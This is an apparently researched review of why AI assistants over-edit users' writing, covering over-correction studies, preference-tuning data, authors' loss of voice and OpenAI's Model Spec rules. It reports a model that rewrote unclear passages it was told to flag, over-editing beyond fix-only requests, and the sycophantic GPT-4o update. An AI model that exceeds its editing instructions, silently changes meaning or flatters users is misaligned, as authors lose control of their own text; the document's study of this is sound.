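The row for unclear passages is the best evidence here on whether the model followed the limits it was given. It was supposed to flag passages whose meaning was unclear instead of revising them. It flagged none, while the copy editor flagged seven. Unless the model interpreted all seven correctly, it rewrote or passed over sentences it should have flagged. Rewriting an ambiguous sentence without flagging it can give it the wrong meaning, and readers then can't tell that the original was unclear.

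The low count for grammar may understate how many grammatical errors models correct. When a model rewrites a whole sentence for readability, it also removes any grammatical errors in it, and the researchers may have recorded only the change in readability. But models also miss errors. August and colleagues cite an earlier test on four manuscripts in which ChatGPT-4 corrected only 86 of the 171 errors that a professional editing service had found.

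These findings come from eight paragraphs. The judges belonged to the same programme as the copy editor, and August and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have favoured a colleague's work. The copy editor had also read each paper in full, while the model was given one paragraph at a time. But three years earlier, Lingard and colleagues too had found numerous neutral or unhelpful changes when they tested ChatGPT as an editor with six scholars who were not native English speakers (*Will ChatGPT's Free Language Editing Service Level the Playing Field*, 2023).

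### Over-correction in grammar tools

Researchers who build grammar tools have studied fix-only requests for longer and on far more text. They distinguish minimal correction, which repairs errors and keeps the original wording, from fluency correction, which may also rephrase a sentence to sound more natural. They call over-editing in a minimal correction task "over-correction". *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto et al., 2026) defines over-correction as changing grammatical text to improve its fluency, or adding irrelevant text such as an announcement that the sentence is now correct.

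Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, measured overcorrection in six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and one small open model, Qwen3-8B. They used 4,384 sentences from essays by learners of English and by native speakers, in which human annotators had marked and corrected the errors. With their plainest prompt, they asked each model to fix all grammatical and spelling errors and to copy any sentence that had none.

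Precision is the share of the model's changes that match the annotators' corrections, and recall is the share of the annotators' corrections that the model made. With the plain request, precision was often below 45%, so more than half of many models' changes did not match the annotators' corrections. Some of these changes were probably valid, because there is often more than one way to correct a sentence. But Karpo and Chernodub describe the unnecessary changes as swapped synonyms, stylistic polishing and rephrased clauses, which resemble the changes van Nuenen found after an open request.

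A second request was for minimal edits. It included the instruction "DO NOT rewrite or paraphrase" and banned stylistic changes and improvements to fluency. For one of the strongest models, precision rose from 58% to 70%, but recall fell from 51% to 31%. In a text with 100 errors, this model would correct 51 and make about 38 other changes under the plain request, but would correct only 31 and make about 13 other changes under the stricter one.

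Recall fell by 6 to 22 points across the models, which suggests that they have trouble telling errors from awkward phrases. When they edit more cautiously, they change fewer of both. Adding eight worked examples recovered part of the loss for six of the seven models. For the same strong model, recall rose to 41% while precision slipped to 66%.

Whether the stricter request is better depends on how much someone minds an unnecessary change. Researchers usually combine the two numbers into a single score that gives more weight to precision:

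F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

The reason is that Staruch and colleagues, in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), consider a wrong suggestion to language learners worse than a missed error. The strong model scored about 56% on this measure with both requests, while most of the other models scored higher with the stricter one. A job applicant who wants every typo gone might prefer the plain request and accept some polishing, but someone writing to a friend might not.

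Changes to the request can reduce over-correction. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.3% on a separate test set when given a much more detailed request, which Karpo and Chernodub had refined using another model. The best single model trained specifically for the task had scored 78.7%. Models also changed less when they received several sentences in one numbered list instead of one at a time.

These tests don't show that the unnecessary changes make text more formal, because the scores only measure whether a change matches the annotators' correction. Most of the sentences also come from essays, where contractions and slang are less common than in messages. None of these studies tested a fix-only request on a casual message, where an unwanted change of register would be easiest to recognise. Van Nuenen used casual texts, but with open requests. The grammar researchers did test fix-only requests, but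 on more formal texts.

Goto and colleagues combined several corrections of the same sentence and kept only the changes that appeared in enough of them. This removed many over-corrections, which means that the unnecessary changes varied more between attempts than the real corrections did. Van Nuenen repeated the rewriting of 50 stories at different randomness settings and found nearly the same overall shift in style each time. So a model may replace different words on each attempt but still tend to shift the style in the same direction.

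## Why the assistant's register appears in edits

An assistant uses the same network to answer questions and to edit text. When asked to correct a message, it usually writes out the whole message again, a word or fragment at a time, and at each step it can copy the author's word or choose another. If training has made polished wording more likely in answers, it may have done the same in edits. Ratings may do little to discourage this, because a rater who didn't write the message can see which edit reads better but often can't tell which still sounds like the author.

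### A score with a distance term

In preference tuning, each output gets a score:

r(x, y)

Here x is the request, including any source text, and y is the output. The formula has no separate term for how much of the source text the model changed. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a score for direct preference optimisation (DPO) that has no such term either. Tuning does include a penalty for moving away from the old model, but if the old model already rewrites everything, that penalty helps to preserve the behaviour.

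A developer who wanted restrained edits could subtract a second penalty:

r(x, y) − λ × d(s, y)

The source text is s, and d is the share of it that the edit changes, from 0 to 1. The weight λ (lambda) is the number of points deducted for a complete replacement.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a correction of a misspelled message scores 1.0 at a distance of 0.05, and a polished rewrite scores 1.3 at a distance of 0.60. Without the penalty, the rewrite wins by 0.3. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters with these preferences would choose the rewrite only 57% of the time, but ideal tuning at a β of 0.1 would multiply its odds by about 20. With the penalty, the rewrite wins only while

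1.3 − 0.60λ > 1.0 − 0.05λ

which holds until λ exceeds about 0.55. At a λ of 1, the correction wins by 0.95 to 0.70, and the same tuning would cut the rewrite's odds to about a twelfth.

No single λ would suit every request, because a translation has to replace nearly every word and a message full of errors needs more changes than a clean one. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) accounts for the number of errors in computer code by penalising only changes beyond the smallest known repair, but prose seldom has one smallest correction to measure against. Counting changed words also gives the deletion of "might" a small penalty, even though it can do more damage than replacing a whole sentence.

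Tuning may take the source text into account even without an explicit penalty. Since x contains both the source and the instruction, a reward model could learn to mark down unnecessary changes if raters had marked them down in enough comparisons. Whether they did depends on how often raters compare edits.

### Edits in preference data

Djuhera and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, sort the requests in public preference collections into 12 categories. Editing was a small category in all four general collections. The last column below is editing's share multiplied by the size of the collection.

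| Collection | Size | Editing | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | 1.6% | 4,400 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 prompts | 2.4% | 1,400 |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | 1.2% | 530 |
| HelpSteer | 10,681 prompts | 2.8% | 300 |

The share was even lower, 0.41%, in SynPref-40M, the collection behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models. By comparison, about one in seven ChatGPT requests is a transformation task. That estimate includes translations and summaries, which the classifiers may have put in other categories, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, edits seem to be considerably more common in people's requests than in these collections.

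Even 0.41% of SynPref-40M's roughly 40 million pairs could be more than 100,000 comparisons of edits. The figures also leave out how many of the requests were only to fix errors and how many of the source texts were informal. Commercial developers keep their preference data private, and it may contain far more editing.

Hardly any of these judgments can have come from the people who wrote the source texts. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, and the more than 1,000 people who rated HelpSteer were mostly judging material from other users' shared conversations. Language models also judged the one collection that consists entirely of corrections. For *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), three models compared 8,093 pairs of corrected sentences. All three agreed on only 59.9% of the pairs, and the researchers drew 2,400 from those. As the title suggests, the aim was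 to judge corrections by their results without counting changes, which is close to scoring with r(x, y) alone.

Some people probably do rate edits of their own writing, since anyone can paste in an email they wrote on a site like Chatbot Arena and vote on the two versions that come back. None of the vote analyses described here separates these votes from the rest.

Having writers rate edits of their own text might not solve the problem. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had people in Britain write paragraphs on political questions and then compare each with an AI version, which they could edit first. The writers strictly preferred the AI version in 63% of cases. That figure covers versions in which a model had improved or rewritten the full paragraph and versions it had generated only from bullet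 points or a numerical rating of the writer's opinion. However, the comparison included only the writer's own draft and the AI version, so someone who wanted just a few errors corrected had no such version to choose.

The researchers also tried something similar to a distance term. They had a model write several paragraphs from a writer's bullet points, then used reward models to pick the one whose political stance would seem closest to that of the writer's own paragraph. This roughly halved the exaggeration of the writer's stance, but writers strictly preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The experiment didn't involve editing a finished text, but it suggests why a developer who wants high ratings might keep λ low. Writers liked some of what the selection removed, including an appearance of greater clarity and confidence.

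### Other explanations for polished edits

Models could polish users' text without any influence from ratings, because they may have learned to do it during supervised fine-tuning. If the example edits turned clumsy emails into smooth ones, the model would imitate that.

Ambiguous requests are another possible cause. A user who writes "Improve this" hasn't specified what to leave alone, and even someone who asks for a correction may welcome a smoother sentence. On this view, the change in register is a reasonable guess at what the user wants.

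A third explanation is that language models are trained to predict text, so whenever a model writes a passage out again, it may replace an unusual phrase with a more common one. This can weaken the author's voice, which consists partly of choices that other people would be less likely to make.

Models may tend to redo work instead of repairing it, whether the work is a letter or a computer program. A model with this tendency treats the source text as a description of what to write and produces its own version.

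These explanations lead to different expectations, although some of the differences are slight:

| Explanation | Fix-only request | Formal source text | Request to preserve voice | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Some polishing remains | Little change in register | Partly effective | No clear prediction |
| Polished examples | Polishing remains if the example edits had it | Little change in register | Partly effective | Rewrites, if the examples were rewrites |
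| Ambiguous requests | Polishing nearly stops | Polishing only after open requests | Very effective | Small repairs once the request is clear |
| Likely wording | Correct but unusual wording disappears | Unusual wording disappears here too | Slightly effective | Unusual code becomes conventional |
| Redoing the work | Many changes, in no particular direction | As many changes as in casual text | Slightly effective | Large rewrites of working code |

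Ambiguous instructions clearly account for part of the problem. Models changed the student essays much less when asked only to fix grammar, and Karpo and Chernodub's ban on paraphrasing made corrections more precise. But even under that ban, about 30% of one strong model's changes matched no annotated correction, and some of those were probably not valid alternatives.

Asking models to preserve the author's voice also only partly worked. In van Nuenen's stories, vocabulary variety still rose by 35%, compared with 53% under the plain request to improve. This is evidence against the ambiguity explanation, but weaker evidence than it first appears, because the request still asked the model to "improve" the story. More varied vocabulary could reasonably count as an improvement that leaves the voice intact.

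The results for formal sources are mixed. The written recollections lost far fewer contractions than the oral histories, as one would expect if models were moving text towards a fairly formal register. But 12 of van Nuenen's 13 features moved in the same direction in recollections, oral histories and Reddit posts. Even the more formal stories gained commas and longer words, so the edits did more than bring casual writing up to an ordinary written standard.

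Redoing alone also wouldn't explain why models from three companies all moved the 13 features the same way. A model that simply wrote its own version of every text would make many changes, but something else must determine what that version sounds like.

Models' tendency to produce likely wording could explain why their edits move towards the assistant's register. The rewritten stories were more predictable to GPT-2 than the originals, which fits this explanation. But GPT-5.4, which changed the stories least, increased predictability the most, and it is odd for a pull towards common wording to increase the variety of vocabulary by half. Which wording is likely also depends on a model's training. If the wording became likely only during fine-tuning or preference tuning, this explanation is the same as one of the other two. To be a separate explanation, it has to apply to base models, and those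 wrote much more like people in the comparisons by Reinhart and colleagues.

The best evidence that models have a general habit of redoing work comes from code, where a taste for professional prose can't explain the rewriting. Zhu and colleagues gave models short programs with small planted bugs. Among the successful repairs with the most excess changes, 63.2% solved the task afresh instead of fixing the bug locally. Asking models to keep as much of the original as possible reduced excess changes by about a third, so ambiguity in the request seems to matter here too. Ratings could still be partly responsible, because a rater comparing two working programs might prefer the one with more safety checks.

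Several causes probably combine. An assistant that habitually rewrites the whole text would have the opportunity to make unnecessary changes, vague requests would give it more room to make them, and example answers or ratings would set the tone of the new version. The findings can't separate the effects of examples from those of ratings, because both would produce nearly the same behaviour. Van Nuenen acknowledges that the experiment on stories could not distinguish the effects of the original training text from those of later training.

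### Emotion words, dashes and raters' tastes

If ratings set the tone, models' edits should match what raters reward. A preference for professional prose would explain the lost contractions and longer words, but not the extra emotion words and dashes in the personal stories.

Abdulhai and colleagues propose a broader version of the explanation. They found that models made student essays both more emotional and more analytical, and they suggest that tuning on the approval of many people favours whatever most readers find convincing. They compare the result to clickbait. Röttger and colleagues also think optimisation for human raters is the most likely cause of the effects they observed. In their study, readers thought that writers with AI help sounded more optimistic (by 9.6 points on a 100-point scale), more confident (7.8) and slightly less angry (−3.7). Averaged over 20 such scales, the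 effect was 6.0 points when a model was asked to "improve" a full paragraph and 10.5 when it wrote one from a rating alone. Neither team compared models from before and after preference tuning, so both proposals remain hypotheses.

Preference data offers some support for this broader view, but it also shows how much tastes differ. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated its effect on an answer's chance of winning at equal length. These are some of the effects, in percentage points:

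| Collection | Feature of the answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Definite opinions instead of neutrality | −8 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | Definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing without criticism | +12 |
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |

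The preference for optimism is consistent with models adding positive words to essays, and the dislike of uncertainty is consistent with their deleting "perhaps". But Reddit users rewarded the slang that models remove, and raters in PRISM penalised definite opinions. A developer who mixed these datasets would be training on conflicting preferences. The estimates are also correlations, and they come from conversational answers rather than edits.

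Raters' tastes vary so much that it is easy to find a collection that matches almost any change after the fact. In a fair test, researchers would first measure how raters in one collection respond to each of van Nuenen's 13 features, then tune a model on that collection and check whether its edits change in the same direction. Dashes would be a useful case because none of the preferences that Movva and colleagues highlight involves them. Unless raters turn out to like dashes, the increase probably came from example answers or was a side effect of some other change.

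### The missing experiment

To find out which stage of training causes the polishing, researchers could compare how the base, fine-tuned and preference-tuned versions of one open model, such as Tülu 3 or OLMo 3, edit the same texts.

The texts should be casual messages that people wrote for a real purpose, in their original spelling. Each version of the model would edit every message twice, once with a request to fix only the errors and once with a request to improve it. A base model hasn't learned to follow such requests, so the prompt, which would be the same for all versions, would need a few examples of messages before and after editing. For the first request, the examples would have to show light corrections, and some should show messages that were already correct and left unchanged. Human copy editors would edit the same messages for comparison.

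Researchers would then count the changes that go beyond fixing errors and measure any shift in formality. If the base version already polished the messages, the best explanation would be that the model defaults to likely wording or tends to redo work. A jump after supervised fine-tuning would point to the example answers, and a further jump after preference tuning to the ratings. But other AI models wrote some of the example answers, so a jump at fine-tuning could still reflect the tastes of earlier raters.

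Writers and strangers would judge edits of the writers' text without knowing where the edits came from. The writers would choose the version they would send, and the strangers would choose the one that reads better. If strangers preferred the polished edits and writers preferred the light ones, developers would have good reason to collect ratings from writers. If both groups preferred polish, changing the raters would achieve little, and developers would need a reason other than preference to keep edits light.

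In an experiment on AI edits, it would help if each author supplied another text written without AI, as a sample of their usual style. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) used such samples to study the reverse case, in which people edited AI drafts to sound like themselves. Their edited drafts remained closer in style to other participants' edited drafts than to their own unaided writing. People may therefore accept a text as theirs while much of the AI's style remains, so researchers would need to measure style as well as ask authors for their opinions.

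No one appears to have published this experiment, though researchers have done parts of it. Li and colleagues followed one model through every stage of training, but had it continue stories instead of editing them. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, which compared how base models and the assistants built from them revise a supplied draft to meet exact requirements, such as adding or removing a given number of words.

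The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B typically left the length almost unchanged across a range of requests to shorten a text. Later training largely fixed this in Llama. In Qwen, it made changes in the wrong direction rarer but made revisions that left the length exactly the same more common. Similar training can therefore affect editing differently in different models, so the missing experiment would need at least two model families. Jiang and colleagues did not measure register or ask any writers for their opinion.

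## What authors notice, accept and lose

Writers sometimes notice that a text has lost their voice and are satisfied with it anyway. Abdulhai and colleagues found this in a writing trial separate from their tests on student essays. They recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini. The second group could use the model however they liked.

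The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users, apparently including 12 who refused to have the model write any of their essay, leaving 27 heavy users. Light users reported that the model had generated less than 40% of their text, and their chat logs supported this. Compared with the people who wrote alone, heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. The published test statistics imply differences of roughly 0.5 and 1.4 standard deviations. Yet heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as the people who wrote alone. With only 27 heavy users, the trial could easily have missed a moderate drop in satisfaction, but not one as large as the drop in voice. Light users' ratings resembled those of the people who wrote alone.

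GPT-4o classified the essays, and the share it labelled neutral was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so if a third of the unaided essays had been neutral, 56% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the heavy users' essays failed to convey their real opinions. That may be right, but the questionnaires they describe asked about AI, creativity and writing preferences, not about money and happiness.

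The trial assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong view on money might have been more likely both to let the model do the writing and to end up with a neutral essay. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but it would mix heavy users with people who barely used the model. The model also generated much of the heavy users' text rather than editing it, so the trial is weak evidence about what happens to a text that someone has already written. It does suggest that a developer who asks users only whether they are satisfied may not find out that their writing has lost its voice.

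### Personalising an AI draft

The 81 participants in the University of Maryland study *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* seem to have noticed less. They chose kinds of writing in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. They wrote two texts alone. For each of the others, they supplied some invented details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft of about 150 words, and they edited the draft to sound like themselves.

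*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* measured style with LUAR, an embedding model trained to group texts by author instead of by subject. To check it, the researchers gave it one unaided text and had it pick the same person's other text from among 81. It was right 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing, so it evidently detects something individual in people's writing, though not reliably.

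Editing moved the drafts towards the participants' own style (by 0.55 on a scale close to Cohen's d) and away from the AI's (by 0.41), but the finished texts were still much more similar to AI-generated text than to the participants' unaided writing, a gap of 1.43. On average, though, participants rated their edited drafts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 chose editing an AI draft, 20 chose writing alone and three chose using the draft unchanged. The researchers had excluded anyone who never changed a draft, so the sample lacks the people most willing to accept the AI's wording.

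Participants' ratings of their own style correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (0.24). This may be because people remove the well-known signs of AI writing, such as em dashes, but overlook less obvious patterns, or because LUAR counts features that people don't consider part of their voice. The comparison texts may also have weakened the correlation, because each participant had only two, both written for different tasks from the edited drafts. Someone's apology and condolence letter may reveal little about how they would write wedding vows.

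Connor Baumler, who led the study, doesn't think researchers should use such a score to overrule the writer. In the University of Maryland's *When AI Writes for You, Can It Still Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler warns against implying that a model "knows what you sound like better than you do". A friend or spouse might also have an opinion about what the writer sounds like, but the study didn't collect readers' opinions.

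Participants' edits ranged from single words, such as replacing "assistance" with "help", to whole phrases. In one text, "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" became "an amazing man". Some participants introduced unusual punctuation and probable typos, which made the drafts closer to their own unaided writing, not just to human writing in general. Users who ask a model only to fix errors, and want their voice left untouched, may therefore be asking it to remove some of what makes their writing recognisable.

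### Suggestions while writing

A loss is harder to notice when the AI suggests words before the writer has chosen any. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o offered 65 of the participants suggestions of up to ten words as they typed.

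The model supplied 53% of the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans'. With its suggestions, the Indians finished 35% faster and the Americans 30% faster. The suggestions also made the two groups' essays more alike, mostly by moving the Indian essays towards American style. Indian essays written with AI were closer to the Americans' unaided essays than unaided Indian essays were (d = 0.22). The shift in the other direction was about half as large (d = 0.12). Both effects are small, and the significance tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent although only 118 people wrote them.

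The emails are better evidence that style changed as well as subject matter, because they mentioned no festivals or dishes that could identify the writer's country. A program trained to guess the country was right for 82.9% of emails written without AI suggestions and 60% of those written with them. Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the AI had only corrected the Indian participants' grammar. The AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups, and the reduction in the Indian essays was not statistically significant, so grammar is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

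One participant who wrote without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and eating sweets for four days. Another, who had AI suggestions, also mentioned lamps and fireworks but accepted phrases such as "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Nothing in the second essay is wrong, and nobody can know what its author would have written alone. These writers had no original to compare with the result, as an author who asks for an edit does, so the experiment may exaggerate how easily such an author would overlook a loss.

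### Writing in a second language

Some people use AI edits specifically to make their English more standard and formal. Wang, Xu and Tan (2025), in *Beyond the Human-AI Binaries*, followed three Chinese researchers in the United States for four months, reading their drafts and ChatGPT logs and interviewing them every two weeks. One, a scientist given the name Alex in the study, asked ChatGPT to "polish" papers, emails and social media posts. Alex wanted "native-speaker level fluency" and said that ChatGPT provided a sense of "security". For Alex, an edit was successful if it removed the "Chinglish feeling".

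Alex had penalised mistakes as a reviewer, and so had reason to expect that readers would do the same. Alex would look more closely for grammatical errors after recognising from the language that an anonymous author was Chinese. A writer who expects such readers may gladly give up some individuality to have the work judged on its content.

Mei, a humanities professor, was more selective. When an edit no longer "sounded human", she told ChatGPT to "edit it but keep my language as much as possible". She once asked it to make a book description more tempting, and it returned a version twice as long. Mei called this purple prose and discarded most of it, but kept the word "vibrant" and adapted some of the phrasing. She also said the clarity she gained from AI helped her present her voice. If a second-language writer lacks the English for a distinctive thought, keeping the awkward sentence does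 not preserve much of the writer's voice.

Three people can show what writers may want from AI, but not how common each wish is. The evidence that clearer writing helps is much stronger. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* reports a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market. Those who received writing help were hired 8% more often and at 10% higher wages, and the researchers found no evidence that employers were less satisfied with them. The experiment was not limited to second-language writers.

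The help in that experiment consisted of suggestions to improve spelling and grammar, as Blumberg explains in an article for MIT Sloan. It did not come from a generative model. The résumés had fewer errors and were easier to read. At least in this market, then, applicants could gain a good deal from corrections alone. The experiment did not include polished rewrites, so it is unknown whether they would have helped applicants more.

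AI help can also make writers more confident, but their confidence can exceed the improvement in their writing. *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026) compared ways of helping non-native speakers use new English slang. The writers found AI rewrites helpful and felt more confident with them, but the rewrites did not reliably raise native speakers' ratings of the writers' competence. A dictionary without AI raised confidence the most, and the native speakers' ratings supported that confidence. In *Beyond grammar* (Huang and Chen, 2026), learners of Chinese also gained confidence from ChatGPT's feedback, which they valued partly because it put little pressure on them. They worried about relying on it too much and about formulaic expression.

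Polishing may also preserve more traces of a writer's background than Alex or a defender of linguistic variety would expect. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) used GPT-4o to polish research abstracts from 2020, some by Chinese authors and some by native English speakers in the United States and Britain. The existing differences in complexity between the two groups were far larger than the changes from polishing.

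The same correction can be welcome to one person and hurtful to another. Black participants in *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) described frustration and self-doubt when writing tools marked African American Language as incorrect. One also said such tools had helped her parents, whose first language was not English, build relationships with business vendors. Her parents wanted help with standard English, while a fluent speaker of another variety may already have written what they meant.

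### What acceptance can and cannot tell

An author who sends an edited text has accepted it, but may not have compared it with the original. Daniel, the third researcher in the study by Wang and colleagues, argued with ChatGPT at length over important work. For minor tasks, though, Daniel would "glance over the changes" and submit the text if everything looked fine. Glancing is a sensible way to save time and it catches ungrammatical sentences, but it is much less likely to catch a missing word. The polished message about the sister's car reads well without "again", so only someone who remembers or rereads the original will notice the word is gone.

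People can fail to notice far larger substitutions. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen. Participants detected only 9% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. The page did not show the two answers side by side, just as an assistant may return an edit without marking its changes. But the participants had no personal stake in these texts, and people presumably know their own messages better, at least soon after writing them.

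People who use AI to write up their own ideas may later forget that the ideas were theirs. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and to write a sentence about each idea. Participants did each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from. When they had come up with the idea themselves but written the sentence with AI, their odds of attributing the idea correctly were 86% lower than when they had done both steps alone. Someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time would then be right about 56% of the time.

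Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who found a text easy to read took this as a sign that they had written it. If this applies to AI edits, an author who rereads a smooth version a week later may be more inclined to see it as their own, even if the edit changed their voice.

Other writers may notice a change but defer to the model. If a second-language writer is unsure whether "I'd be happy to stop by" promises more than "might come by", they have good reason to trust a fluent editor. *Should AI Mimic People?* cites research in which users often trusted AI too much, partly because they overestimated its accuracy.

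Many authors like the new version better, as most of the writers did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. This is a good reason to accept an edit, but it doesn't make the edit faithful. The person who wrote the message about the car might find the polished offer more gracious and send it without meaning to promise a visit. How far an author's approval should excuse such a change is an ethical question.

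Rejections are also hard to interpret. Participants in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues rejected nearly 88% of the suggestions they were shown. More than two-thirds of the rejected suggestions disappeared within half a second because the person kept typing, so many writers probably never read them.

### Approval as training data

These problems matter more when developers train models on users' approval, as OpenAI has done. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement about a faulty update that April, says OpenAI uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models. In a longer account, OpenAI explains that the update added a reward signal based on those ratings. The updated model was excessively supportive, and OpenAI withdrew it. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the changes had weakened its main reward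 signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

A thumbs-up applies to a whole answer, and OpenAI's statements do not separate edits from other answers. They also do not indicate that the company counts copying or sending an edited text as approval. If users rate edits by how satisfied they are, the heavy users in the essay trial might well have given a thumbs-up to essays that they thought had lost their voice.

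Grammarly, a writing assistant, can collect more specific evidence because its users accept or dismiss individual suggestions. The company reported that users were less likely to accept suggestions about clarity, which left its designers unsure when to show them. They began with a model that estimated whether a suggestion was good enough to display, then adjusted the feature using feedback and results from live use. This is evidence that acceptance influences which suggestions users see, but it doesn't show that acceptance trains the model that writes them.

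Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, states in its help page *Product Improvement and Training Control* that it may train its models on the content of individual users' accounts unless they opt out. That content is not the same as a record of which edits people accepted, but Grammarly appears to learn from those decisions too. The clearest statement of this comes from an outside analysis on a Harvard website, which describes each choice to accept or ignore a suggestion as data for the algorithm that Grammarly can use to improve its service. Grammarly's own outline of how the product works lists a step called "Learn" after the user's decision, and says this step concerns the user's interactions.

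## Whether an assistant's tone rules should govern the user's text

Besides using raters' preferences, developers write documents describing how they want their models to behave and use them in training. These documents partly describe the assistant voice, which is the tone and style a developer wants in the model's own replies. It is less obvious whether that voice should extend to an email or essay that a user wrote and will send under their own name.

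### OpenAI's rules on tone and on editing

The most detailed public rules for tone are in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which the company has revised several times. By default, replies should be professional, courteous and "not overly casual", more like a colleague's than a friend's, but without stuffiness or business jargon. A user should feel able to show them to a coworker, teacher or doctor. Context can change the default. If a user opens with "yooooooooo", the right reply is "Yo! What's up?", and OpenAI counts "Hello! How can I assist you today?" as a violation.

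A neighbouring rule on clarity is broader. It says "responses and embedded content" should be succinct and well organised, with correct spelling, grammar and punctuation. Embedded content presumably means text such as a letter or caption inside a reply, so the corrected message about the sister's car seems to qualify. On its own, this rule would have a model fix the comma splice in that message even if the user had asked only about spelling.

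A third passage points the other way. When a user or developer asks a model to "transform" a text, such as by translating or reformatting it, OpenAI wants the model to leave everything else unchanged. In the example given, someone asks a model to add type labels to a short function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function uses zero as its starting minimum, so it gives the wrong answer whenever all the numbers are positive. If the output goes straight into another program, the model should add the labels and leave the bug alone. In a chat, it should also leave the bug in place, but tell the user about it and suggest a fix. By the same logic, a model asked only to fix an essay's grammar would make those corrections and mention a weak argument without replacing it.

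OpenAI gives each of its instructions one of five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. Both tone rules are guidelines, the lowest level. The rule against unrequested changes is one step higher, at user level. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that context alone can shift a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default. So when a user asks only for fixes, the assistant should not apply its professional tone to the text at all. Over-editing is a fault by OpenAI's own standards. The company accepts that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs.

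The ranking helps less with "improve this", because the user has asked for changes without listing them. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users who make ambiguous requests want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. This avoids a lot of pointless questions, but in editing it could easily pull a text towards the average. In a more encouraging, though incidental, example, a user asks for a more engaging version of a self-introduction that begins "Hi All, excited to join this amazing group". The approved answer, which begins "Hi everyone, I'm Fiona!", is a complete rewrite but just as casual as the original.

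Other rules in the Spec show why the assistant's voice is a poor pattern for someone else's prose. OpenAI wants its models to be generally hopeful and to avoid excessive hedging, which is reasonable for a chatbot that used to add too many disclaimers. In a student's essay, though, "perhaps" may be part of the claim, and the author may not feel hopeful. A model that applied these rules when editing would add positive words and remove hedges. Edited essays do show both changes, but nobody has shown that the rules caused them.

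Raters' preferences also may not fully explain the models' professional tone. OpenAI says it trains its models to follow the Spec, so some of that tone may be deliberate policy. The Spec only states OpenAI's intentions, so it can't show how much.

### The 2026 revision and Claude's constitution

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, built around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the company has retired most of the detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer, so the professional default of 2025 may no longer be policy in its old form. Existing models won't have dropped that default immediately, and OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around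 five core values*, 2026). Newsroom America's summary does not mention the rule against unrequested changes in transformation tasks.

Adapting to people's preferences is harder in an edit than in a reply. Someone who tells ChatGPT to be brisk and formal has expressed a preference about ChatGPT's answers, not about their own birthday messages. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which compares the old and new versions, summarises the new section on memories and earlier conversations as advice to use a person's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. A model that remembers a user's earlier messages could learn how that user writes, but it could also apply the wish for formal answers to everything the user pastes in.

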